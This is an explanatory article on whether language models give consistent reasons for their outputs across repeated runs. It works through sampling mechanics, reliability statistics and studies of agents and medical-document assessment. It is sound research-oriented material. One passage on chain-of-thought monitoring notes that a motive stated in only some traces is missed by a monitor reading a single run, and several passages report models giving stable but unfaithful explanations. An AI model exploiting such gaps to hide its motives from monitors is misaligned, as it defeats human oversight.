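# How stable are language model self-explanations across repeated sampling?

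## What a self-explanation is and why it changes between runs

A self-explanation is any text a language model generates that gives a reason for its behavior or describes its state. It can come before, during or after the answer. Developers, auditors and safety researchers read these texts for clues to how a model reached a decision. But the same model, given the same request twice, can produce the same answer with different reasons.

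Suppose a shop sends a model the same request twice, asking whether to refund a customer for a broken kettle. Each complete response is one run. The model approves the refund both times. Its stated reason in the first run is that the kettle arrived damaged, and in the second that the customer has ordered for six years without an earlier claim. Both facts are in the customer's file, but the shop can't tell from the responses alone whether either explanation of the decision is right.

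### How sampling produces different texts

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through one step with a toy customer-support agent that has four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. The model gives them raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. To turn these scores into probabilities, the software raises the constant e to the power of each score, which gives 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, and divides each result by their sum, 19.125. Looking up the order gets 63.7%, escalation 20.2%, clarification 14.2% and denial 1.9%.

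The decoder, the program that picks the token, then lays the four probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and generates a pseudo-random number. If the number is 0.50, it falls in the first stretch and the agent looks up the order. If it is 0.70, it falls in the second and the agent escalates, even though the model's scores are the same in both cases.

Temperature controls how much the random draw matters. The software divides every score by the temperature before converting it to a probability. At a temperature of 0.5, the leading token in the example rises to 86.9%. At 2, it drops to 45.3%, and "denial" rises to 7.9%. As the temperature approaches zero, the decoder picks the top-scoring token every time. Even then, a commercial service may return different texts, because hardware and serving conditions can slightly change the scores.

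Each chosen token is added to the input for the next step, so a different draw at the fifth token changes the probabilities for the sixth and every later token. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 possible sequences of twenty tokens.

At most steps, though, chance has little effect on which token the model picks. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens of reasoning that the model Qwen3-8B wrote on competition mathematics. Entropy here measures how evenly the probability is spread over the candidate tokens at each step. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, which means one candidate had nearly all the probability. Only a fifth exceeded 0.672. The most uncertain tokens were often connectives and openers such as "wait", "however", "since" and "suppose", where the argument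 can change direction.

One such token can change the model's final answer. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) took single responses from GPT-3.5, swapped in likely alternatives at each position, and let the model finish the text 30 times from each. In one trivia question, the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney, stayed the most likely outcome until the model had to name an actress born on a certain date. After it wrote "Mia", the answers shifted sharply to Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. The researchers found at least one abrupt shift like this in 63% of the questions in a letter-joining task, 27% in a set of school mathematics problems and none in a coin-flip task, with 30 questions per task. GPT-3.5 is now an old model. The method also tracks only the final answer, so the reasons given for a coin-flip answer could still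 vary a good deal even where no shift was found.

Uncertainty about a token need not reflect a change in reasoning. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens serve to plan the solution; many of the rest vary the phrasing or calculation without changing the plan. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) separates three choices that a single step mixes together: whether to write a connective, which connective to use, and what substantive content to write. In models trained heavily on mathematics or distilled from reasoning models, connectives and formatting accounted for 26 to 41% of the most uncertain positions. Connectives can still matter, since in one reasoning model the choice of connective carried measurable information about the first content word after it. Even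 so, two traces can differ on almost every line and give the same reason, so anyone who measures stability has to decide what counts as a difference.

### Many traces, one answer

Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, write the probability of an answer as a sum over all the explanations that could precede it:

p(answer | question) = Σ p(answer | explanation, question) × p(explanation | question)

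The kettle shows what this implies. Say that the model's traces fall into four groups by their main reason, with these invented probabilities:

| Main reason in the trace | Chance of this reason | Chance of approval given it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kettle arrived damaged | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| The claim falls within the return period | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| The customer has no earlier claims | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
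| A refund costs less than a dispute | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.90 |

The model approves 90% of the time, so two independent runs both approve 81% of the time. In 26% of all pairs, both runs approve for the same reason (the sum of the squared products), and in 55% they approve for different reasons. The reasons therefore differ in about two thirds of the pairs where both runs approve. An auditor who checked only the answers would miss this difference and call the model fairly consistent.

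*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore measures the two quantities separately. Its score first measures agreement on the answer, then stability among only the traces that support the most common answer. It compares traces claim by claim, using a model to check whether one claim follows from another, because methods based on similarity of wording take less compute but can rate contradictory claims as similar.

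Self-explanations can vary little between runs. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) compared the explanations models gave when judging who or what had written a text, across three judgments of each of 200 texts. On an overlap score from 0 to 1, the evidence cited by the model Argon agreed at 0.94 and that cited by Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.93. Agreement on which factor had been decisive, which is usually what an investigator wants to know, was lower, at 0.79 and 0.72 for the same two models.

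### Traces, later reasons and reports of a state

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes on the way to its answer. Each token feeds into the next step, so the trace helps produce the answer. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) tested this influence by giving one model's trace to other models, with explicit statements of the answer removed. On 100 clinical calculation problems, sharing a trace raised agreement among the models from 25% to as much as 66%, and they converged on wrong answers as well as right ones.

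A reason given after the answer cannot have influenced that answer. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, prompted models of 1 to 70 billion parameters to explain their previous output on three classification tasks. The explanations largely matched human judgment but did not fully follow the models' decision process. A model that writes a reasoning trace can also give the user a separate explanation, which may differ from the trace. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) uses a judge model to look for cases where the trace contains a guess but the explanation presents a careful derivation.

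Variation between runs means something different for reasoning traces than for explanations given after the answer. Two different traces may be two real routes to the same answer. When a model answers in a single token and explains itself afterwards, the computation that produces the scores for that token has no randomness of its own under controlled conditions, as Hydari and Iqbal stress. Both runs therefore share the same computation, and if their explanations of it contradict each other, at least one is false.

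The last kind of self-explanation is a report of an internal state, such as confidence or strain. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), for example, four models rate how aversive they find a task. Nobody has an independent measurement of that state to compare with the rating, but researchers can change something that should be irrelevant and check whether the rating changes.

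### A new run, a new wording, a new judge

Only the random draws differ when the same request is run again, but that can be enough to change how a model interprets its instructions. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), a study of the probabilities that models attach to words such as "very unlikely", found incompatible interpretations of the same instruction in traces from different trials. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer it is meant to explain. In the same study, it narrowed the spread of answers for "very unlikely" and sharply widened it for "possible" in several frontier models.

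Rewording a prompt changes its text but keeps its meaning. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) gives an example with three phrasings of one clinical case. The model gave the same diagnosis for two of them and a different one for the third, while the clinical concepts it cited had a Jaccard overlap (shared elements divided by the elements in either set) of only 0.042. Each new wording is also a new run, so some of the difference may come from random sampling rather than the phrasing. Separating the two effects requires several runs of each wording.

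Results can vary when a new judge reads the same text. A judge is a person or model that decides, for example, whether a trace cites the customer's order history. One judge might count the phrase "a loyal customer" as a citation and another might not. This variation comes from the measurement, since the output of the model under study hasn't changed.

### Why a stable reason can be false

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. A plausible explanation only has to sound reasonable. Plausibility is easy to check by asking readers, but faithfulness is hard to check because the real process is usually unknown. Researchers mostly test faithfulness by editing the input and checking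 whether the answer and explanation respond as they should. Parcalabescu and Frank object that these tests instead measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. Faithfulness requires this consistency, but consistency doesn't prove faithfulness, because the answer and the explanation might come from different parts of the network.

Repeating the request does not answer this objection. If the refund depended on the customer's postcode but every run cited the damaged kettle, the explanation would be stable and false each time. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports something close to this in cases where a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two conditions. The step-by-step reasoning in those pairs was 96% as similar as in pairs with matching answers. In one pair, both traces included the same three facts about a Japanese astronomer,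 a comet and a guitar teacher but reached opposite conclusions, so those facts cannot explain why the answer changed.

The researchers removed the passages in which the model attributed its answer before they compared the traces. Those attributions did change, so the removed text may have contained part of the real reason. GPT-4o was an exception because its reasoning changed measurably along with its answer. Two of the other models produced only three and six reversed pairs, so the result rests on little data for them.

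A stated reason can also change from run to run without being false. Suppose either the damage or the clean record would be enough on its own for the model to approve the refund. A run that cites only one of them gives a true but partial reason. This model would get a lower score on a measure based on matching reasons, although a reader would learn more about the decision from ten pooled runs than from any single run. Pooling can also collect false reasons, however.

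These distinctions matter for chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or, more often, other models read reasoning traces to detect misbehaviour or its causes. A monitor normally sees only one run. If a motive affects a model's behaviour in every run but appears in only four traces out of ten, a monitor that relies on the trace to state the motive will miss it 60% of the time.

### Early work on agreement as a sign of confidence

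Researchers first studied variation between sampled explanations mainly to estimate confidence. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) first asked models how confident they were in their explanations. The models' ratings averaged 94% and were too high and too uniform to separate good explanations from bad. The researchers then measured how much explanations agreed across ten paraphrases of each question and, separately, across five samples at a temperature of 1. For a pair of reasoning traces, agreement was the share of all steps in the two traces that had a matching step in the other trace.

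Correct answers came with higher agreement than wrong ones. Agreement also rose with faithfulness on four of five datasets. If this trend holds, repeated sampling would be an easy way to test whether an explanation is faithful. But the evidence for the trend is weak. All of it comes from one model, InstructGPT, and the faithfulness measure gives a single value per dataset, so there are only five data points. The measure involves cutting a trace short and checking whether the model still reaches the same answer. Parcalabescu and Frank classify this type of test as a check on consistency.

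In the same year, Becker and Soatto used the sum over explanations to score a model's confidence in an answer. They sampled five explanations per question, gave more weight to those that the model judged to follow logically from the question, and averaged the answer probabilities that each explanation produced. With GPT-4-turbo, the score ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 86% of the time, against 80% for the best rival method. They call an explanation "stable" if it makes the model strongly favor one answer. Because the score measures confidence in the answer, it can be high even when all five explanations leave out what produced that answer.

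## How the reliability of an explanation is calculated

To calculate the reliability of an explanation, researchers first have to turn the text into data. The calculations come from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, which developed them for people who score differently when they take the same test twice. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research that applies such methods to language models.

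### From text to data

The simplest option is a yes/no code. In the refund example, a judge could read each explanation and record 1 if it cites the customer's order history and 0 if it doesn't. The average over many runs is the citation rate for that request. If the rate is p, the variance between runs is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.5 and zero when every run agrees.

A judge can instead list every factor that an explanation cites. If one run cites the damage and the return period, and another cites the damage and the order history, they share one of three factors, a Jaccard overlap of 0.33. The list keeps more of the explanation than a single code does, but it gives a passing mention the same weight as the decisive reason. To record that difference, the judge can rate how heavily the explanation relies on a factor such as the order history, say from 1 to 5.

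Software can also convert each full explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how close two embeddings are. This doesn't require choosing the factors beforehand. But explanations from one shop will look somewhat alike whatever their reasoning, so both embedding similarity and Jaccard overlap need a baseline, such as the similarity between explanations of different requests. Both measures also score pairs of texts, whereas the formulas below need a score for each text.

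Judges add their own coding errors. Researchers usually check for these with Cohen's kappa, which measures how much more two judges agree than they would by chance.

### True scores, retests and parallel forms

Classical test theory starts from a simple equation:

observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average score over infinitely many runs of the same request. If each run is coded yes or no for whether the explanation cites a particular reason, the true score is the long-run fraction of runs that cite it. A false reason that appears in every run still has a true score of 1, because the score measures only how often the model cites the reason.

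As long as the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the two variances add up, and reliability is the share that comes from true scores:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

A study of one model usually compares requests, called items, the way a school test compares pupils. In such a study, a reliability of 0.8 means that 80% of the variance in the scores comes from lasting differences between requests and 20% from error.

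Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, adapts the standard ways of estimating this share. Test-retest reliability becomes consistency across independent runs of the same prompt with the same settings. Parallel-forms reliability becomes consistency across prompts that differ in wording but not in meaning. A model can be reliable in one sense but not the other. For example, it might give the same reasons in every run of "Explain your decision" but, for some requests, give different reasons when the prompt reads "Justify your decision".

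Small changes in a prompt's form can greatly affect a model's answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes a case in which researchers relabelled two options in moral dilemmas from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and many of the models' preferences reversed.

Unlike a person retaking a test, a model without memory doesn't get tired or remember the questions. But unannounced updates can change its output between sessions, so the 2026 workflow recommends retesting even at a temperature of zero. It also warns about research software that saves a reply and returns it when the same request is repeated. The runs would then match perfectly because the reply was reused, so the match wouldn't measure the model's reliability.

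Test-retest reliability also depends on how researchers access the model. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) compared ratings of metaphors from two independent sessions. The correlations between sessions were 0.97 to 0.99 through the programming interface, but 0.66 to 0.91 for GPT-4o-mini through the ChatGPT website. Websites may add memory or custom instructions and often don't let the user fix the model version or settings. A test-retest figure from the programming interface may therefore be a poor guide to the reliability of the product that customers use.

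### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) can handle any number of runs, whereas an ordinary correlation compares two at a time. It does this by splitting the variance into a part between items and a part within items. In this example with invented ratings, a judge rates two runs of each of four requests on how heavily the model's explanation relies on the order history.

| Request | Run 1 | Run 2 | Average |
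|---|---|---|---|
| Broken kettle | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Late parcel | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Wrong size | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Change of mind | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

The variance between the two runs is 0.5 for the kettle, 0 for the parcel, 0.5 for the wrong size and 0 for the change of mind, an average of 0.25. The variance of the four requests' averages is 2.5. This includes 0.125 from variation between runs, because averaging two runs halves the run variance. Subtracting it leaves a variance between requests of 2.375. The ICC is 2.375 / (2.375 + 0.25), or 0.90.

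Papers report several versions of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). ICC(1,1) suits repeated runs, because the first run of one request doesn't correspond to the first run of another. The other two versions suit studies that use the same set of wordings for every request. ICC(2,1) treats the wordings as a sample from many possible ones and counts it as error when one wording raises every score. ICC(3,1) treats the wordings as fixed and, in its usual form, ignores such a shift.

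The final 1 in these names means that the coefficient describes a single measurement. A "k" in its place means that the coefficient describes the average of k measurements, which is always more reliable if the single measurement has any reliability. If one run has reliability R, the average of k runs has reliability kR / (1 + (k − 1)R). *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026), which tested how consistently models classify users' states, reports single-run values of 0.93 to 0.99 for several measures and values above 0.999 for the average of four runs. By the formula, 0.93 for one run gives 0.98 for four, so the values above 0.999 can't apply to all of those measures. The single-run value is the relevant one for a monitor that reads one trace.

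Researchers often call an ICC of 0.75 or more good, 0.50 to 0.75 moderate and below 0.50 poor. Lin gives 0.70 to 0.90 as the common benchmarks for established psychological tests of people.

### How unreliability limits other findings

Random error in a measure weakens its correlation with everything else. The correlation that a researcher can expect to observe is the real one multiplied by the square root of the two reliabilities:

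observed correlation = real correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

A measure with a reliability of 0.40 cannot be expected to correlate above √0.40, or about 0.63, even with a perfectly measured criterion. If the criterion has a reliability of 0.60, the limit falls to 0.49.

Suppose a researcher edits customers' files to measure how much the order history affects each refund decision, then checks whether the explanations cite it more often where it matters more. The correlation is 0.45. If the citation score has a reliability of 0.40 and the measured effect has no error, the underlying correlation is 0.45 divided by the square root of 0.40 (0.63), or about 0.71, so the explanations are more faithful than the observed correlation suggests. Averaging five runs would raise the reliability of the citation score to 0.77 and the highest correlation the researcher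 could expect to observe from 0.63 to 0.88, which would bring the observed correlation closer to the underlying one.

### Separating the sources of error

Classical test theory combines all error into one term. This is a problem when the error has several sources, because more runs reduce sampling noise but not the error from an unusually worded prompt. Generalizability theory gives each source its own variance term. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) describes the theory's two stages. A generalizability study estimates how much variance each source contributes, and a decision study uses those estimates to calculate how reliable other designs would be.

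For explanations collected with several wordings and several runs of each, the coefficient is:

item variance / (item variance + item-by-wording variance / wordings + run variance / total runs)

"Total runs" here means all the runs for one item, across its wordings. The item-by-wording variance measures how much a wording's effect on the scores differs between items. For example, "Justify your decision" might make the model cite the order history for late parcels but not for broken kettles.

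In a hypothetical example, a yes/no code has a variance of 0.10 between items, 0.04 from the interaction between item and wording, and 0.06 between runs.

| Design for each item | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| One run of one wording | 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.04 + 0.06) | 0.50 |
| Ten runs of one wording | 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.04 + 0.006) | 0.68 |
| Unlimited runs of one wording | 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.04) | 0.71 |
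| Two runs of each of five wordings | 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.008 + 0.006) | 0.88 |

Running five wordings twice each is far more reliable than running one wording ten times, though both designs use ten runs. With one wording, reliability cannot exceed 0.71, no matter how many runs are used.

Worse, a study that used only one wording would not detect the problem, because it would count the item-by-wording variance as a real difference between items. It would report a reliability of 0.14 / 0.20 = 0.70 for one run and 0.96 for the average of ten. These figures are correct for that one prompt, but much too high as estimates of how reliably the model explains itself when users phrase things in their own way.

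Researchers can estimate the item-by-wording variance only if they repeat some wordings for each item. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, crossed 300 writers with two tasks, six text encoders and four scoring methods. It had only one score for each of the 14,400 combinations, so it had to treat the interaction of all four as part of the residual error.

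Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) show in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that the ICC can depend heavily on which facet varies. They studied explanations that one model writes for features, which are patterns of activity inside another network. These are not self-explanations, but the measurement problem is similar. For one scoring method, the ICC was 0.86 and 0.93 in the two networks when only the phrasing of the explanation changed, but it fell to about zero when the researchers drew a new random set of example texts. A team that had tested only paraphrases would have trusted these scores. Embedding similarity between the explanations would not have revealed the problem either, since it stayed high while the scores varied.

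Before researchers can calculate a coefficient, they have to decide which differences should not matter, because not all variation is error. Van der Ben and colleagues also changed the collection of texts they drew examples from, and they point out that a feature may score differently on computer code because it responds to something specific to ordinary prose. A user may also want different explanations from differently worded prompts, such as one that asks for the legal basis of a refund and one that asks what persuaded the model.

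A decomposition can also show that obvious remedies such as switching models won't help much. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of school mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much the pupils later learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the variation in error. The models shared much of the rest, so switching between them would not remove it.

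### Rankings and fixed thresholds

The coefficient in the worked example is relative. It measures how well the scores preserve the order of the items, so it doesn't change when every item's score shifts by the same amount. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), which proposes a system for scoring AI advice to professionals, gives an example in which every score rises by one level between two scorings and the correlation between them is still 1.0.

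An absolute coefficient counts these shifts as error. If the wordings in the example also differ in their overall effect with a variance of 0.02, the standard deviation is 0.14, so a typical wording raises or lowers the citation rate by about 14 percentage points across all requests. Ten runs of one wording then give a coefficient of 0.10 / 0.166 = 0.60 instead of 0.68. The drop is smaller for two runs of each of five wordings, from 0.88 to 0.85, because the shifts partly cancel out.

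An audit with a fixed threshold needs the absolute coefficient. Suppose the shop's auditor reviews any type of refund for which more than half of the explanations cite the order history. For late parcels, 43% of explanations cite it under one wording and 57% under another. If every other type of refund shifts by the same 14 points, the ranking is unchanged and the shift does not affect the relative coefficient. But the auditor reviews late parcels only under the second wording.

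The auditor can also express the error in the units of the score. With ten runs of one wording, the error variance is 0.04 + 0.006 + 0.02 = 0.066, and its square root, the standard error, is about 26 percentage points. With two runs of each of five wordings, the standard error is about 13 points, which is still too large to tell which side of the line a rate of 57% falls on.

### Agent answers on GAIA and FRAMES

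*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) is one of the larger applications of the ICC to repeated runs. It tests agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, on two benchmarks. GAIA has questions at three levels of difficulty that may require calculation, web searches or other tools. FRAMES has questions that require combining information from several documents. In the main experiments, agents answered each question 64 times, covering all 165 GAIA questions and a random 50 from FRAMES, and another model judged whether each answer was correct.

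The ICC ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA. For FRAMES, the paper's summary gives a range of 0.50 to 0.71, but the detailed results include 0.74 for GPT-4o with web search. The researchers conclude that the estimates settle after 8 to 16 runs on the more structured tasks and need 32 or more on the hardest ones. These figures describe answers rather than explanations, because the study counts two runs that both reach the right answer as identical, whatever reasons they give.

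The advice on the number of runs also depends partly on the formula. The paper measures the variance between questions as the plain variance of the question averages, without subtracting the run noise those averages still contain. In the refund example, that would mean using 2.5 instead of 2.375. The leftover noise shrinks as the number of runs increases. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, the reported ICC fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64. The leftover noise alone would produce a fall from about 0.48 to 0.30. A corrected formula would remove most of this drift, although an estimate from two runs would still be imprecise.

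The number of runs a researcher needs also depends on what they want to measure. Mustahsan and colleagues show that a fixed number of runs measures average accuracy more precisely when spread over more questions. With typical variances, four runs on each of 100 questions give a standard error 68% lower than 40 runs on each of ten. But someone investigating one disputed refund needs repeated runs of that request. If the model cites the order history in about half its explanations of that refund, ten runs leave a margin of error of roughly 31 percentage points either way, and reducing it to 10 points takes about 96 runs. In Lin's suggested workflow, the researcher sets such a margin in advance and samples until the estimate reaches it.

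### When the items hardly differ

The ICC is a ratio, so it can be low because the runs vary a lot or because the items vary little. Suppose the four refund requests had received ratings of 4 and 5, 4 and 4, 5 and 4, and 4 and 4. The runs differ exactly as much as before, with an average variance of 0.25. But the requests now have nearly the same averages, and the ICC drops from 0.90 to −0.20. (A negative estimate means that the items differ even less than run noise alone would lead one to expect. Researchers usually read it as zero.)

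GPT-4o had the lowest ICC in the agent study, 0.30 on the hardest GAIA questions, largely because it answered only 6.6% of them correctly, which left little difference between questions to detect. GPT-5 had an ICC of 0.63 on the same questions, and Mustahsan and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-5 is more consistent. But the published figures imply that GPT-4o was more repeatable, mostly because it kept failing. Its run variance was about 0.044, against 0.094 for GPT-5. For answers scored as right or wrong, twice the run variance is the chance that two runs of the same question get different scores, which was about 9% for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-5.

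On FRAMES, GPT-5 with web search had an ICC of 0.50 and GPT-4o with web search had 0.74. GPT-5 was less repeatable, with a variance between runs of about 0.089, compared with 0.063 for GPT-4o. Its ICC was also lower because the variance in its success rates between questions was half as large.

In an even clearer case, *Toward AI epidemiology* had Gemini 2.5 Pro score 57 treatment plans for rheumatology patients twice. The scores for how well the plans followed policy matched exactly in 84% of cases, with an ICC of 0.83. The risk scores matched in 88% of cases, but their ICC was only 0.16 because 52 of the 57 plans fell into the high-risk category.

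Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, found a similar contrast in the number of brands that models name when they recommend products. For Gemini, the variance between runs was about the same in two datasets, at 0.069 and 0.082. The first dataset had 250 different questions, and five runs of each gave a coefficient of 0.96. The second had five versions of one question about gifts, whose results barely differed, and the coefficient was 0.27 (confidence interval 0 to 0.52). Żatuchin works for a company that sells a product based on the method, and had to withdraw several results from the first version of the paper because they came from synthetic data. The corrected version now recommends a pilot study and a rule instead of a fixed number of runs. Under the rule, which follows from the formula, the number of runs needed to reach a coefficient of 0.80 is four times the run variance divided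 by the item variance.

A high ICC can mislead in the opposite direction. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) had three models mark the same 291 exam criteria five times each. The ICCs were 0.79 to 0.87, which most researchers would call good, but exact repeatability was only 36 to 50%. The criteria differed enough for the ICC to stay high despite frequent small changes in the marks, which could matter to a student one mark below a pass.

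This matters for self-explanations because models often give the same reason in many cases. If a model cites the damaged product in nearly every refund, its explanations are stable in the everyday sense, but the ICC for citing damage may still be close to zero. The low ICC correctly indicates that the code can't distinguish one refund from another, but it doesn't show that the model's explanation for a given refund changes between runs. A reader needs the run variance or the rate of exact agreement alongside the ICC to tell whether the explanations are nearly uniform or change from run to run.

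### One test-taker or a population

So far, all variation between runs has counted as error, which assumes that a model is like one person taking a test several times. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) describes the alternative that a model's probability distribution may be more like a population, from which each run draws one individual. It notes that earlier researchers had taken both views. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) still describes the question as unresolved and treats each model as an individual because most studies do. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) does the same, and repeats the same tests in independent runs to measure how reproducible each model's responses are.

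The reliability coefficient can change greatly depending on whether the study treats the model as one test-taker or each run as a separate respondent. Suppose a model rates, on a scale of 1 to 5, how much the order history influenced its decision, and rates it again later in the same conversation. Suppose also that the variance is 0.25 between requests, 0.80 between runs of the same request, and 0.20 between the two ratings within a run. If the model is one test-taker, the study compares requests and counts the remaining variance as error, so the reliability of a single rating is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.20. If each run is a separate respondent, the study compares runs of the same request, so the reliability for any one request is 0.80 / 1.00 = 0.80.

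The higher figure is harder to interpret because the model's first rating is in its context when it gives the second, and models tend to continue a conversation coherently. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin argues that this kind of agreement is a property of the conversation, not evidence of a stable trait. Lin also warns against treating 1,000 responses from one model as 1,000 independent participants, since this makes the results look far more precise than they are.

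When Sühr and colleagues treated models as populations, the models' answers to a personality questionnaire varied too little for the statistical analysis without special prompts, even at higher temperatures. They created variation by fixing the first answer or by giving the model a persona, with statements such as "I love to hike". But a coefficient based on personas partly measures how consistently a model plays its assigned personas.

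Whether differences between runs should count as error depends on what the self-explanation is supposed to explain. When a model gives reasons after a single-token answer, it makes sense to count the differences as error, since every run explains the same computation. Reasoning traces, however, may record different routes to the answer, in which case a coefficient that counts the differences as error will penalize accurate traces.

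## Medical device assessments repeated on identical requests

To show that a medical device meets regulations, experts check its documents against a list of requirements and record the reason for each judgment, which other people may have to verify years later. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, Suzuki (2026) tested whether language models that draft these assessments return the same draft each time they receive an identical request.

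Each draft has a label (Satisfied, Not satisfied or Cannot determine), a comment of two or three sentences explaining the label, and quotations from the documents as evidence. The comment and quotations are the self-explanation, and the requested format puts them after the label. Most of the models also wrote a reasoning trace before the draft, but Suzuki compared only the drafts.

### Seventy requests, ten runs each

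Suzuki built 70 prompts from documents that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes about blood glucose meters. Each prompt contained between 12,000 and about 500,000 characters of documents and one requirement from FDA guidance, such as a minimum number of test strips. The study tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through two routes. Claude models, for example, are available through Anthropic's Claude API and through the cloud service Amazon Bedrock. Each of the 14 combinations of model and route, called deployments, received every prompt five times on each of two consecutive days, in requests that were identical to the last byte.

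Suzuki compared the label, cited files, cited passages, exact quotations, comment and full output across runs of each prompt. A prompt counts as changed if any two of its runs differ. The quotations, comment and full output have to match character for character. Cited passages count as the same if the quotations overlap by even one character in the same place in the same documents, so the counts of prompts with changed passages are minimums.

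Every deployment returned different outputs for at least one prompt, and 12 of the 14 changed at least one label over the two days. The table shows seven deployments on their first day, with the number of prompts out of 70 on which each field changed.

| Model and route | Label | Files | Passages | Quotations | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
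| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 5 | 11 | 13 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 5 | 11 | 19 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 11 | 23 | 37 | 70 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude API | 13 | 32 | 42 | 44 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure OpenAI | 18 | 17 | 25 | 30 | 70 |

Claude Opus 5.5 changed its comment on all 70 prompts, but this is weak evidence that its reasons changed, because even a moved comma counts as a change and Suzuki did not compare what the comments meant. The cited passages are a better guide, although some changes in them follow automatically from a change of label. The prompt instructed models to give no quotations with the label "Cannot determine", so switching to or from that label also changes the passages. Of the 11 label changes by Opus 5.5, 8 involved that label.

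The clearest figures therefore come from prompts where the label stayed the same in all five runs. Opus 5.5 cited different passages across runs on 13 of its 59 such prompts (22%), and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so on 30 of 57.

These counts depend on the number of runs, since extra runs can only add changes. The chance that two runs of the same prompt give different labels doesn't depend on how many runs there are. It was 8% for Opus 5.5 and 14% for GPT-6 Luna through Azure, the highest of the 14 deployments. A zero in the table doesn't prove that the labels are stable, because a label that switches in three runs out of ten will still come out the same five times in a row about one time in six.

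### One document, two opposite labels

The paper prints two of Opus 5.5's five runs on one prompt. The requirement was at least two meters in a study and at least ten measurements per glucose level on each meter. In run 3, the model labelled the requirement Satisfied, referring to the precision studies and quoting the sentence that gives their number of meters as ten. In run 4, it labelled the requirement Not satisfied and quoted a different part of the same document, on studies of interference and of hematocrit (the share of red cells in the blood), where testers had used five meters with two replicates each. In the other three runs, it answered Cannot determine.

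The requirement refers to "this study", and the two runs applied it to different studies, even though the prompt included a section heading to narrow down which one was meant. Some of the variation may therefore come from the difficulty of interpreting a sentence of guidance outside its original document, which might have made a human assessor hesitate as well.

A reader who saw only one of these runs would have little reason to doubt it, because each comment supports its own label and each quotation comes from the document. Overall, 99% of the quotations from Opus 5.5 appeared word for word in the files it cited. A check for invented evidence would therefore have passed nearly all of them, but it can't detect that the model might have chosen other evidence and reached the opposite conclusion. Comparing the files cited in the two runs wouldn't have revealed this either, because both cited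 the same one.

### Less reasoning, another route, another day

When Suzuki reduced reasoning on the eight deployments that allow it, the number of prompts with a changed label rose in seven of them, even though a shorter reasoning trace leaves fewer points where chance can change the text. For GPT-6 Luna through the OpenAI API, the number rose from 14 to 42. Some of Luna's calls reached the output limit without a usable answer, and Suzuki counted each of those as a change in every field. But the number also rose for Claude Haiku 5.5 through the Claude API, from 13 to 24, with no such failures reported. Suzuki did not test the cause, but one possible explanation is that different traces often converge on the same answer, and a model without a trace loses this benefit.

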